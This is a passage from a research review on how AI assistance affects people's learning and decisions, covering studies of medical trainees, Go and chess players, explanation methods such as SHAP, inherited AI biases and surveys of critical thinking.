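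The second result depends on an odd definition of advice, which treats any AI probability below 95% as a verdict of "benign". If the AI gave a cancer a probability of 80%, a trainee who called the nodule malignant counts as having overridden a mistake, even though the 80% they saw points towards cancer. Only five verdicts were wrong at the 50% cutoff, and raising the cutoff to 95% adds errors only on cancers with probabilities between those two values, so at least eight of the 13 "wrong" verdicts must be of this kind. The result at the higher cutoff therefore mostly measures how readily trainees recognised these cancers. The AI workshop did help with that, since trainees who had attended it found 83% of all the cancers when they had AI during the task, compared with 71% for those from the ordinary workshop.

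The 50% cutoff is closer to what trainees would have understood as advice. Discrimination between right and wrong verdicts did improve, with d′ rising from about 1.18 to 1.41, but only because trainees accepted more of the right ones. Anyone who gets better at diagnosis will agree with right verdicts more often, even if they ignore the AI. Suppose a trainee gets 68% of the scans right without seeing the AI's output. If the AI's mistakes fall on scans of average difficulty for her, her answers will contradict about 68% of its wrong verdicts, which is roughly the share that both groups rejected.

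To isolate the AI's influence, the researchers could check how often trainees working without AI disagreed with its verdicts on the same five scans. Cusacovich and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Spanish family doctors. Even then, five scans would be too few to show whether people had learned to recognise an AI's mistakes in general.

The evidence on calibration is similarly limited. The AI workshop narrowed the gap between unaided trainees' average confidence and their accuracy by 3.4 points, but it raised their accuracy by about as much, so they may have been no better at knowing which of their answers to doubt.

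### Shared mistakes

Three doctors who judge the same scan are most useful to each other if they make different mistakes. To measure shared mistakes, He and colleagues used a common-error index. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many others in the same group also got it wrong, then averaged these counts. A trainee who made two mistakes, one shared with five others and one with six, would score 5.5.

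The index falls when people make fewer mistakes, even if the remaining mistakes are just as concentrated on a few scans. If every scan were equally likely to fool people, then:

expected index = (group size − 1) × error rate

For the group with no AI in the first experiment, this is 83 × 0.322, or about 26.7. The actual index was 47.1, 1.76 times as high, because people misjudged some scans far more often than others. The table gives this ratio and a second measure, the dependence penalty, for each group.

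| Group | Error rate | Expected index | Actual index | Ratio | Dependence penalty, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI | 32.2% | 26.7 | 47.1 | 1.76 | 5.1 |
| AI in workshop only | 29.0% | 24.1 | 41.3 | 1.72 | 6.4 |
| AI during task only | 24.5% | 20.3 | 25.7 | 1.26 | 2.3 |
| AI in both | 18.7% | 15.5 | 21.2 | 1.37 | 2.0 |
| Second experiment, no AI | 22.2% | 17.5 | 31.9 | 1.82 | 5.2 |
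| AI for first 15 scans | 12.3% | 9.7 | 18.4 | 1.89 | 2.6 |
| Reduced AI in workshop | 17.6% | 13.9 | 29.4 | 2.12 | 5.8 |

He and colleagues conclude that trainees who practised with the AI later made more varied mistakes. Their index fell from 31.9 to 18.4, but the ratio didn't fall. Fewer mistakes are enough to explain that whole fall, and most of the smaller fall after the AI workshop in the first experiment. Only trainees who were using the AI at the time had a much lower ratio, perhaps because it corrected them on scans that most people working alone misread.

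The dependence penalty measures what shared mistakes cost a committee. If three people are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

If three people were each right 67.8% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority would be right 75.6% of the time. When the researchers formed every possible trio from the group with no AI, the majority was right only 70.5% of the time. The penalty is the 5.1-point difference.

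This measure also depends on how many mistakes people make. Suppose half the scans fool 10% of people and the other half fool 50%, which gives a penalty of 4.8 points. If training halves both rates, the penalty drops to 2.1, although the mistakes are exactly as concentrated as before. In the second experiment, the penalty fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. By a similar rough calculation, it would have fallen to about 2.5 if each scan had fooled proportionally fewer people.

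The two workshops with AI give better evidence of shared blind spots. The penalty after them was higher than in the control groups (6.4 against 5.1, and 5.8 against 5.2), and by the rough calculation, it should have been only 5.6 and 4.2. The ten AI-labelled examples may have taught everyone the same incomplete rule. Even so, the majorities in trios from these workshops were right more often than those in trios without AI (73.3% of the time against 70.5%, and 86.1% against 82.1%).

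### When people got the answer and learned nothing

People don't always learn from being given complete answers. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning, or learning as a by-product of doing something else. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat.

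Every fact came up three times, with different meals. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact. For someone who improved, the learning score was:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A person who rose from 50% to 67% would score 0.34. Each of three experiments, with 221 to 268 people, tested a different kind of help from a simulated AI. Each also included two comparison conditions without AI. In both, people answered and then learned whether they were right, and in one they also got an explanation.

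| Help from the AI | Learning with AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers while it was available. But only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than being told whether an answer was right or wrong, and a replication confirmed this. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who were told only that avocados contain a lot of fat had to work out which meal this favoured, a step that people who also saw the recommended meal could skip.

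The second row is harder to explain. Both groups answered first, but people who then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned about a third as much as people who saw a verdict on their answer and the same explanation, so committing to an answer was evidently not enough. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, so they may have treated its explanation as optional, whereas those who read "Not quite" knew that they had something to learn.

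The AI was always right in these experiments, so they don't show what people would learn from a wrong explanation. The final questions came within minutes, so the experiments also don't show whether the learning lasted. Gajos and Mamykina didn't compare the three kinds of AI help in one experiment. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design, the one that worked, and to the recommended answer in the other two, which may account for some of the difference. The explanation-only design also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others (0.388 against 0.255).

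The AI gave the medical trainees its recommendation as a probability, and they still learned. They practised one kind of judgement 15 times, so if they ignored the AI on one scan they could still learn from the next, whereas the nutrition test gave people a single chance to learn each fact. The trainees were also competing for a prize in their own field. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

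Better explanations may offset some of the harm a recommendation does. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had an AI predict what a person would probably choose and explain how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, without making their assisted decisions less accurate.

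### One tip and the rest of the strategy

An AI can also give people part of a strategy and let them work out the rest. In Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, players ran a virtual kitchen and had to chop, cook and plate four burgers as fast as possible. An algorithm compared earlier players' moves with the best possible ones and picked the simple rule that would save the most time.

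In the harder version, with 1,011 players, the chef left after two rounds and the others had to work without the chef for four more. The algorithm's tip was to have the server cook twice. This looked like bad advice, because the server cooked slowly and experienced players had suggested having the server cook only once. By the final round, 19% of players given the algorithm's tip had found the fastest possible solution, compared with fewer than 1% of players given the human tip, a simpler algorithm's tip or no tip.

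Players with the tip also came to use parts of the best strategy that it didn't mention, such as having the server chop once. They followed the tip more often as the rounds went on, which suggests they were testing it against experience. Paying people to follow the tip in the first two rounds after the chef left raised the share who still followed it in the last round by 18 percentage points, but saved only 0.4 steps out of about 37.

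The tip stayed on the screen throughout these rounds, so they did not test how players would perform without it. Players also may not have understood why the unstated steps worked. Once the server is cooking, the other worker is free to plate, so a player might choose that step without having planned it. Testing players in a new kitchen with different workers would show whether they had learned a principle or only the solution to one puzzle.

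### Go players after 2017

Professional Go players have had years to learn from AI, and they have to compete without it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In February 2017, Leela became the first publicly available program to play better than the best humans. For any position, such programs show several good moves, with the chance of winning and the likely continuation after each.

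In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) used a later program to analyse 749,190 moves from professional games played between 2015 and 2019. Before Leela's release, each opening move lowered a player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. After the release, this loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also chose the program's top move more often.

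Every group of professionals had access to the programs, so the researchers compared players who probably used them more with players who probably used them less. Players under 27 improved more than older ones. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where there was much less interest in AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An earlier program that was weaker than professionals had produced no improvement. These patterns make AI a likely cause, though younger players may also have changed their training in other ways.

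Better moves could come from a deeper understanding of the game or from memorised openings. Memorised moves should help mainly at the start, because the same early positions recur in many games while later positions are nearly always new. The younger players' extra improvement was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. By subtraction, it was only about 0.02 points per move over moves 31 to 180, roughly a tenth of the figure for the first 30.

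This fits memorisation well, but Choi and colleagues explain it differently. The consequences of a move are hardest to foresee when few stones are on the board, so players had the most to learn about openings. A player could have learned a sound general principle about openings that is of little use in a fight in the middle of the board.

Studies of new moves in Go don't show whether players learned to judge moves for themselves or copied a program. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and linked better decisions to moves that players had not made before. Players may have discovered these moves themselves or taken them from a program. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge of the game advanced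 while the diversity of play fell. That could happen because players copied the same lines or because they independently recognised the same good moves.

A better test would use positions outside the openings players had studied. Researchers could alter a familiar position by one stone so that the program's usual move became a mistake. Only players who had memorised the move without understanding it would still play it.

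### Chess computers as opponents

Early chess computers gave players less to memorise than later ones. They played a single move in reply without showing the chance of winning or the likely continuation, so people learned mainly by playing against them. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. They could compare Western Europe with the Soviet Union because chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989.

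Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on the Elo scale. Against a previously equal opponent, that increases a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The regions had followed similar trends before 1977, and the gap closed after 1989, though much else changed in the Soviet Union in those years. The gains went mainly to players weaker than the best machine on sale, and players with fewer chances to practise against people benefited more. Gaessler and Piezunka knew only which region a player lived in, so the effect on players who used a computer was probably larger.

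These players improved against human opponents after practising against machines, which is a form of transfer. Remembering one machine's replies would have helped them little in a tournament, so they had probably learned something more general about chess.

However, the transfer was incomplete, as players with access to chess computers were less likely to win games in which their opponent blundered. Unlike people, who blunder when they are tired or distracted, a chess computer plays at a consistent level. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that players who trained against computers had less practice at spotting such lapses, and suggest building training programs that occasionally make human mistakes.

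## Experiments on which features people come to treat as important

People who practised against chess computers learned which moves worked, but an AI can also teach people which facts to pay attention to. An estate agent who sees an AI's price for an apartment may change her own. If she also sees that the balcony raised the AI's price, she may start looking for balconies when she prices other apartments without the AI.

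The usual way to show what influenced a prediction is feature attribution, which gives each feature of a case a contribution to the result. If a balcony's contribution is +$500, the balcony adds $500 to the predicted price of that apartment. The contributions add up, at least approximately:

predicted price = average prediction + contribution of balcony + contribution of location + …

Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to a case, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP treats the features as players on a team and applies a rule from game theory for dividing the team's winnings among them.

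Both methods describe the model rather than the housing market. Apartments with balconies may also tend to be newer, in which case the model could attribute the effect of the building's age to the balcony. An agent who told an owner to build a balcony because of the $500 might be giving bad advice, even if the model's prices were accurate.

### Lending money to strangers

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested whether these explanations change how people weigh features, and whether the change lasts once the AI is gone. In their first study, 607 members of the public played a lending game for real money. In each round, a player had 10 units and saw ten traits of a borrower, such as how patient, competitive and agreeable the person was. A player who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid it and nothing if the borrower didn't. The borrowers were real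 people who had decided whether to repay in an earlier study.

Players made ten decisions alone and then 20 with an AI that predicted whether each borrower would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait contributed to it. Everyone then judged the original ten borrowers again without AI. Players didn't learn how any loan had turned out until the end. The study can show what explanations add to predictions, but it had no control group that worked without AI throughout.

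The researchers used players' decisions to estimate how much weight the players gave each trait, as one could do with radiologists' decisions about nodules. The table shows how the explanations changed three of these weights.

| Trait | Contribution in the explanations | Change in weight with explanations visible | Change in weight after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly negative | +240% | +149% |
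| Patience | Strongly positive | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | Not significant |

The increases look large partly because players initially gave these two traits much less weight than agreeableness. Among players who saw only predictions, no weight changed significantly between the first ten decisions and the last ten.

Players had already been somewhat reluctant to lend to competitive people, and the explanations reinforced this. They had also relied heavily on agreeableness, which hardly affected the AI's predictions. They relied on it less while the explanations were visible but went back to their old habit afterwards. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people hold on to lessons that confirm what they already believe. A long bar may also be more memorable than a short one, which would make it easier to learn that a trait matters than that it doesn't.

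The explanations made players' decisions worse. The table shows how often they made the choice that earned them more money.

| Group | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The AI alone was right about 69% of the time, so both groups would have done better to copy it. When it predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, players with explanations refused to lend in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction. The AI's prediction already took competitiveness into account, so a player who rejected the borrower because of the long negative bar was counting the same trait twice.

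Competitiveness alone was also a poor predictor of repayment. About 77% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 80% of the others. A player who lent to everyone would have been right more often than the AI. After the AI was gone, players who had seen explanations lent to only 44.7% of the most competitive borrowers, while the other group lent to 54.7%.

### Property experts who already had opinions

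In their second study, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 people who had worked in the German property industry for an average of almost 14 years to price apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts first used sliders to show how many euros they thought each feature added to or subtracted from the price per square metre. This recorded their beliefs directly, whereas in the lending game the researchers had to infer participants' beliefs from their decisions.

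The experts then priced eight apartments with no AI, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations showing the contribution of each feature. Afterwards, they all used the sliders again without AI. Their beliefs about each feature had moved by an average of €166 with no AI, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with explanations.

The researchers modelled the new belief as a mixture of the old one and the contribution the expert had seen:

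new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × explanation

The researchers estimated that seeing explanations raised w by about 0.25. An expert who thought a balcony added €200, and then saw explanations in which it added €600, would therefore move about a quarter of the way, to about €300.

But w, the weight of the explanation, depended on whether the explanation agreed with the expert's belief. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if both had the balcony raising the price. The table shows the estimates of w. Those for confirming explanations are calculated from the reported regression.

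| Expert's confidence in the old belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The difference in the top row was not statistically significant. But confident experts moved about three times as far towards an explanation that agreed with them as towards one that didn't.

This could widen disagreements. Suppose two confident experts see explanations in which a balcony adds €600. One thinks it adds €200, and the other thinks it subtracts €200. With the weights in the bottom row, the first expert's estimate rises to €380 and the second's rises to −€80. Their estimates started €400 apart and are now €460 apart, even though they saw the same information and both moved towards it. If both had given the explanation a weight of 0.45, the gap would have shrunk to €220.

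Bauer and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias because, in a simple model of rational learning, the weight people give new evidence doesn't depend on whether it agrees with what they already believe. That model assumes people know how reliable the evidence is, but nobody told the experts whether the AI's prices were right. Someone who has sold apartments for 14 years can reasonably suspect an AI that treats balconies as a defect. *Expl(AI)ned*, an earlier working paper by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), reported that people's trust in the AI's accuracy influenced how they adjusted their beliefs. Letting experts check the AI's prices against real ones would help separate bias from sensible doubt.

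In both studies, people's ideas about the features changed only when they saw explanations. But the medical trainees in the experiments by He and colleagues learned from predictions alone, shown as outlined nodules and probabilities, perhaps because a pattern is easier to find in a scan than in a list of ten personality traits.

### From Frankfurt to Chemnitz

The property experts also priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany, without AI. The housing market there is very different from those in Frankfurt and Cologne, and Bauer and colleagues found that different features best predict prices. The table shows the experts' average estimates in euros per square metre.

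| Share of Green voters | No AI | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |
| Difference | 479 | −541 | 2,952 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €652 and a low share subtracted about €613, a difference of about €1,265. Experts who had seen these figures applied the same idea to Chemnitz, where their estimates for districts with high and low shares differed by €2,952, more than twice as much. Most of this effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most.

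Each expert priced only one Chemnitz apartment, so these averages come from small groups and the size of the difference is very uncertain. The effect in districts with many Green voters was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The negative difference among experts who saw only predictions is probably due to chance and shows how much these averages can vary.

The spillover didn't detectably make the experts' estimates worse either, even though they had carried a belief into a market where they had little reason to trust it. The researchers compared the estimates with real prices and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

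### Office plants and penthouses

People can also mistake what predicts an outcome for what causes it. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022), 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. Others also saw counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different prediction. For example, the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

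The nine factors in the experiment included renting a penthouse, which is usually a result of a high salary rather than a way to get one; possible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree; and things that seemed irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. Participants rated how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

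Explanations did not significantly change people's expectations compared with seeing the prediction alone, but they raised ratings for recommendations. People were no more convinced that owners of office plants earn more, yet they were more willing to suggest that Tom buy a plant. Explanations made little difference to advice about degrees or about choosing between the public and private sectors, which people already thought would affect pay.

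In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor linked to higher salaries doesn't necessarily cause them. With the note, recommendations fell to about the same level as among people who had seen only the prediction. The note didn't significantly change how predictive people expected the factors to be, so it seems to have stopped them from mistaking correlation for causation without making them dismiss the AI altogether.

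The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and every factor in them favoured a higher salary, whereas a real system would also cite factors that lower it. Participants gave their ratings while they could see the explanation, so the experiments can't show whether their beliefs about causes would have lasted until the next day. The note may also have worked partly because participants guessed from it what answer the researchers wanted.

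### Employment counsellors and graduates

An AI's explanations may contradict what people have learned from years on the job. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied this at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there judged whether newly unemployed people were at risk of being out of work for a year or more. An AI rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep the rating or change it.

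The researchers randomly assigned six job centres to two versions of the system. At three centres, 77 counsellors saw the rating and a risk score. At the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six features that had contributed to the rating. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and the researchers later checked who had found work.

To find out where counsellors disagreed with the AI, the researchers looked at which ratings counsellors changed when they weren't shown explanations. The clearest disagreement was over university graduates. The AI associated a degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, but counsellors tended to lower graduates' risk ratings.

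For people the AI rated as high risk, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without in ordinary cases. When the explanation included a degree, they were about 14 points less accurate than counsellors without explanations in similar cases.

The loss was larger when counsellors changed the rating. Without explanations, changing a high-risk rating was associated with a fall in accuracy of about 43 points in ordinary cases. The fall was only about 16 points in cases where an explanation would have included a degree, so counsellors' doubts about the AI may have been more useful for graduates than for other people. When counsellors were shown the explanation with the degree in it, the fall was about 28 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the disagreement drew counsellors' attention to the degree and away from other facts about the person.

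These counsellors resemble the property experts who resisted explanations that contradicted them, but the experiment didn't measure what they believed after the AI was removed. The analysis included 5,728 cases but only six centres, so local differences in graduates or jobs could explain part of the result. Many outcomes also occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a degree may have affected job prospects differently.

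### A mistake that outlasted the AI

People can also adopt an AI's mistake without being given any explanation. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants decided whether tissue samples came from patients with an invented disease. Each sample was a square of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half, it was positive if it had more light cells. Everyone learned their rule and passed a practice test before starting.

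An AI then labelled 60 samples for some of the participants. It got 50 right but mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Under the first version of the rule, these ten samples were negative and the AI labelled them positive.

In the first experiment, participants with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for participants without it. The second experiment, with 199 people, added a later test in which everyone judged 25 more samples without AI. Former AI users got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never had the AI. Some former users made many more of these errors than others.

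The second test also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Participants who had used the AI put 58% of them in the category the AI had wrongly used for the 40/60 samples, compared with 43% for the control group. Vicente and Matute describe this as the bias spreading to new cases.

The AI labelled samples with 20% or 30% dark cells as negative and those with 40% or more as positive, as if the cutoff were about 35% instead of 50%. Anyone who had learned this cutoff would call a 50/50 sample positive, so former users may have been consistently applying a wrong rule. They still treated colour as the important feature and changed only the proportion of dark cells they required to call a sample positive. In the regression for judging nodules, this would be a change in the constant b₀.

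They may also have needed time to start looking carefully again, as Vicente and Matute suggest. A third experiment with 197 people gives some evidence against this. People who used the AI got 37% of the 40/60 samples wrong with it and 33% wrong over 40 trials without it, a fall that was not statistically significant.

Other participants in this experiment did the task alone first. They got 7% of the 40/60 samples wrong on their own and 37% wrong when they began using the AI, so being able to do the task alone did not protect them. About 81% of participants in the experiment said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing did not protect them either.

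### Replication and warnings

Vicente and Matute have since replicated the lasting effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), which also tested whether a warning could prevent it. In the paper's third experiment, with 243 people, the AI was always wrong on samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells. Some of its users read beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. A control group read the same warning but never used the AI. The table compares errors on the affected samples in this experiment and the second 2023 experiment.

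| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors later, with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI, no warning | 35% | 18% |
| 2023 | Never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2026 | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026 | AI and warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026 | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Again, former AI users who had read no warning made significantly more errors than people who never had the AI. This replication is useful, but one by a separate team using a different task would be stronger evidence.

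The warning's effect is less clear. After the AI was gone, people who had read the warning did not make significantly more errors than the control group, which Vicente and Matute take as a sign that it protected them. But they also did not make significantly fewer errors than former AI users who had read no warning. Their 15% error rate was about halfway between those of the other two groups, so the warning could have helped a lot or hardly at all.

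In another of the 2026 experiments, with 198 people, the same warning reduced errors overall. While they had the AI, people who had read the warning were fooled by about 17% of the affected samples, compared with about 30% for people who hadn't. The wording may also matter. In an experiment with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the AI phase than those who read nothing about its accuracy. Students who read that it was right 80% of the time did not make significantly fewer errors than those who read nothing, but the effects of the two descriptions didn't differ significantly.

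In these two experiments, the warnings did not significantly change how people classified the 50/50 samples. People who read that an AI makes mistakes may check its answers more closely without knowing which of their own habits came from it. Telling them that it gets the 40/60 samples wrong might work better, but someone would first have to discover the error.

### From people to an AI and back

An AI may have learned its mistake from people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a small bias from one group of people to an AI and then to another group. First, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. When the researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers,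 it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

Training can exaggerate a bias in this way when the answers in the data are noisy. Suppose 53% of the answers are "sad", and nothing in the pictures predicts which ones. A model that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, while one that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only about 50.2%, so training for accuracy favours the more extreme model. Glickman and Sharot tested this with random labels, 53% of them "sad", and the model answered "sad" every time. When they used accurate labels and switched just enough to make 53% "sad", the bias stayed at 3 points.

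Another 50 people then did the task with the model that had learned from human answers. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs. Before using the model, they had answered "sad" about 50% of the time. With it, the share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's, so they weren't simply copying it.

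People who saw answers from other humans didn't become more biased. Both the answers and the label seem to have contributed to the difference. The share of "sad" responses reached 55% by the end both when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's and when they presented human answers as an AI's.

Working with an accurate AI improved people's own judgments. In another of Glickman and Sharot's tasks, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right before seeing the AI's answer. With an AI that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People noticed the accurate AI's influence more, although by Glickman and Sharot's measures both AIs had changed their answers about equally.

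The researchers also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. People who saw these pictures later chose white men more often when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

The AI was still present in the face and dot tasks, so they don't show how long its influence would last after people stopped using it. The faces experiment also didn't include a second AI trained on the answers of people who had used the first, so it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. The bias could instead level off or fade, since people who did the task without AI tended to correct their initial bias with practice.

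### When the AI's weights are worth adopting

It makes sense to adopt an AI's weights if they predict outcomes better than your own in the cases you will face. But even good weights can lead to bad decisions, as they did in the lending game, partly because players used a trait to overrule a prediction that already included it. Similarly, someone who learns from an AI that penthouse tenants earn more can use this to estimate salaries, but not to work out how to raise them.

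The weight a person gives a feature can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. Suppose a radiologist has always judged nodules mainly by size, but then learns from her software to judge them mainly by how ragged their edges are. Researchers could test whether the change helped by checking which rule is right more often on nodules where the two disagree, provided that doctors know the true diagnosis.

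Suppose two hospitals each have 100 such nodules, half small and ragged and half large and smooth. At her own hospital, 40 of the 50 small, ragged nodules are cancerous, compared with 10 of the 50 large, smooth ones. At the other hospital, many patients have ragged scars from old infections, so only 15 of the 50 small, ragged nodules are cancerous, while 30 of the 50 large, smooth ones are. The table shows how many she would get right.

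| How she judges the nodules | Her own hospital | The other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| By size, as before | 20 | 65 |
| By edges, like the software | 80 | 35 |
| By edges at her own hospital and by size at the other | 80 | 65 |

Copying the software greatly improves her performance at her own hospital, so testing her only there would make copying look like expertise, even though it makes her worse than she was before at the other hospital. Only someone who has learned when ragged edges matter does well at both.

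In a withdrawal test with such nodules, researchers would have to score answers against the true diagnoses. If they counted agreement with the software instead, the radiologist who always copied it would score perfectly at both hospitals.

The 40/60 tissue samples tested whether people had learned the right cutoff, because the AI's cutoff and the correct one gave different answers and the proportion of dark cells determined which was right. Former AI users did worse on these samples, so they had learned an error. The Chemnitz apartment tested whether property experts would drop a belief in a market where it might not apply. They kept it, though their accuracy did not change significantly. The medical trainees scored better on new scans, which suggests that they had learned something useful, but they took the test at only one hospital.

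## Surveys, self-reports and brain recordings

Public debate about AI and critical thinking draws more on a few surveys and one study of brain activity than on experiments like these. Surveys can cover people's real work and habits formed over years, which researchers can't easily recreate in a laboratory. But surveys rely on self-reports, and they compare people who chose to use AI a lot with people who chose to use it less.

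### What office workers say about their thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks, yielding 936 usable examples. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically (yes or no) and how confident they were in themselves and in the AI. They also rated how AI had changed the effort of six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas, on a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more).

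People said they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves. They reported that thinking took less effort overall with AI. The remaining effort had shifted from gathering information and writing drafts to overseeing the task by verifying information and adjusting drafts.

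Lee and colleagues asked people about visible signs of critical thinking, such as checking a source, because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. They did not test anyone's thinking, although Fortune (2025) reported that leaning too much on tools such as ChatGPT was "associated with weaker critical thinking". The survey also has no comparable figure for tasks done without AI, so the 59% could be a fall, a rise or no change.

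Reported effort is a poor measure of ability. An experienced lawyer may notice at once that a contract is missing a clause and report almost no effort, while a trainee works hard for an hour and misses the gap. If AI points out the gap to the trainee, she will truthfully report much less effort, whether or not she could have found it alone. Effort doesn't reliably indicate vigilance either, as Skitka's flight-simulator experiment showed.

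The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may come partly from differences between tasks. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in a party invitation and to summarise a contract. She trusts it with the spelling and sees nothing to think about, but she doubts the summary and checks every clause. Her greater confidence goes with less critical thinking, although AI has not changed how she thinks. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of task and for people's confidence in doing it, but not for how serious a mistake would be. If the AI really is better at spelling than at contracts, her reliance on it is also appropriate.

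### People who think less may choose AI more

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. Gerlich proposed that cognitive offloading links the two. The survey came closer to measuring ability than Lee and colleagues' survey did, because it combined self-ratings with performance-based assessments, according to PsyPost (2025). Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants about their dependence on AI.

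A correlation like this can arise even if AI has no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose half the people who take a reasoning test dislike effortful thinking. They score lower because they get less practice at reasoning, and they also use AI more often because it saves them effort.

| | People | Heavy AI users | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy effortful thinking | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Dislike effortful thinking | 100 | 80 | 60 |

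The 100 heavy users average 64 points and the other 100 people average 76. Because of self-selection, a survey would show a 12-point gap even though no one's score would change if they gave up AI.

Researchers can try to remove the gap by comparing people who enjoy thinking equally, but they have to measure that enjoyment with a questionnaire, and some people will be misclassified. If a fifth of each group were put in the wrong category, heavy users would still score about 9 points lower than other people in the same category. The adjustment would remove only a quarter of the gap, even though enjoyment of thinking was its true cause.

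Low scores could also lead people to use AI more. A student who fails her first statistics test may turn to a chatbot for help, and a survey at the end of term will then show a heavy user who is weak at statistics. In one of the puzzle experiments by Wu, Yao and colleagues, the weaker players asked for help earlier and more often.

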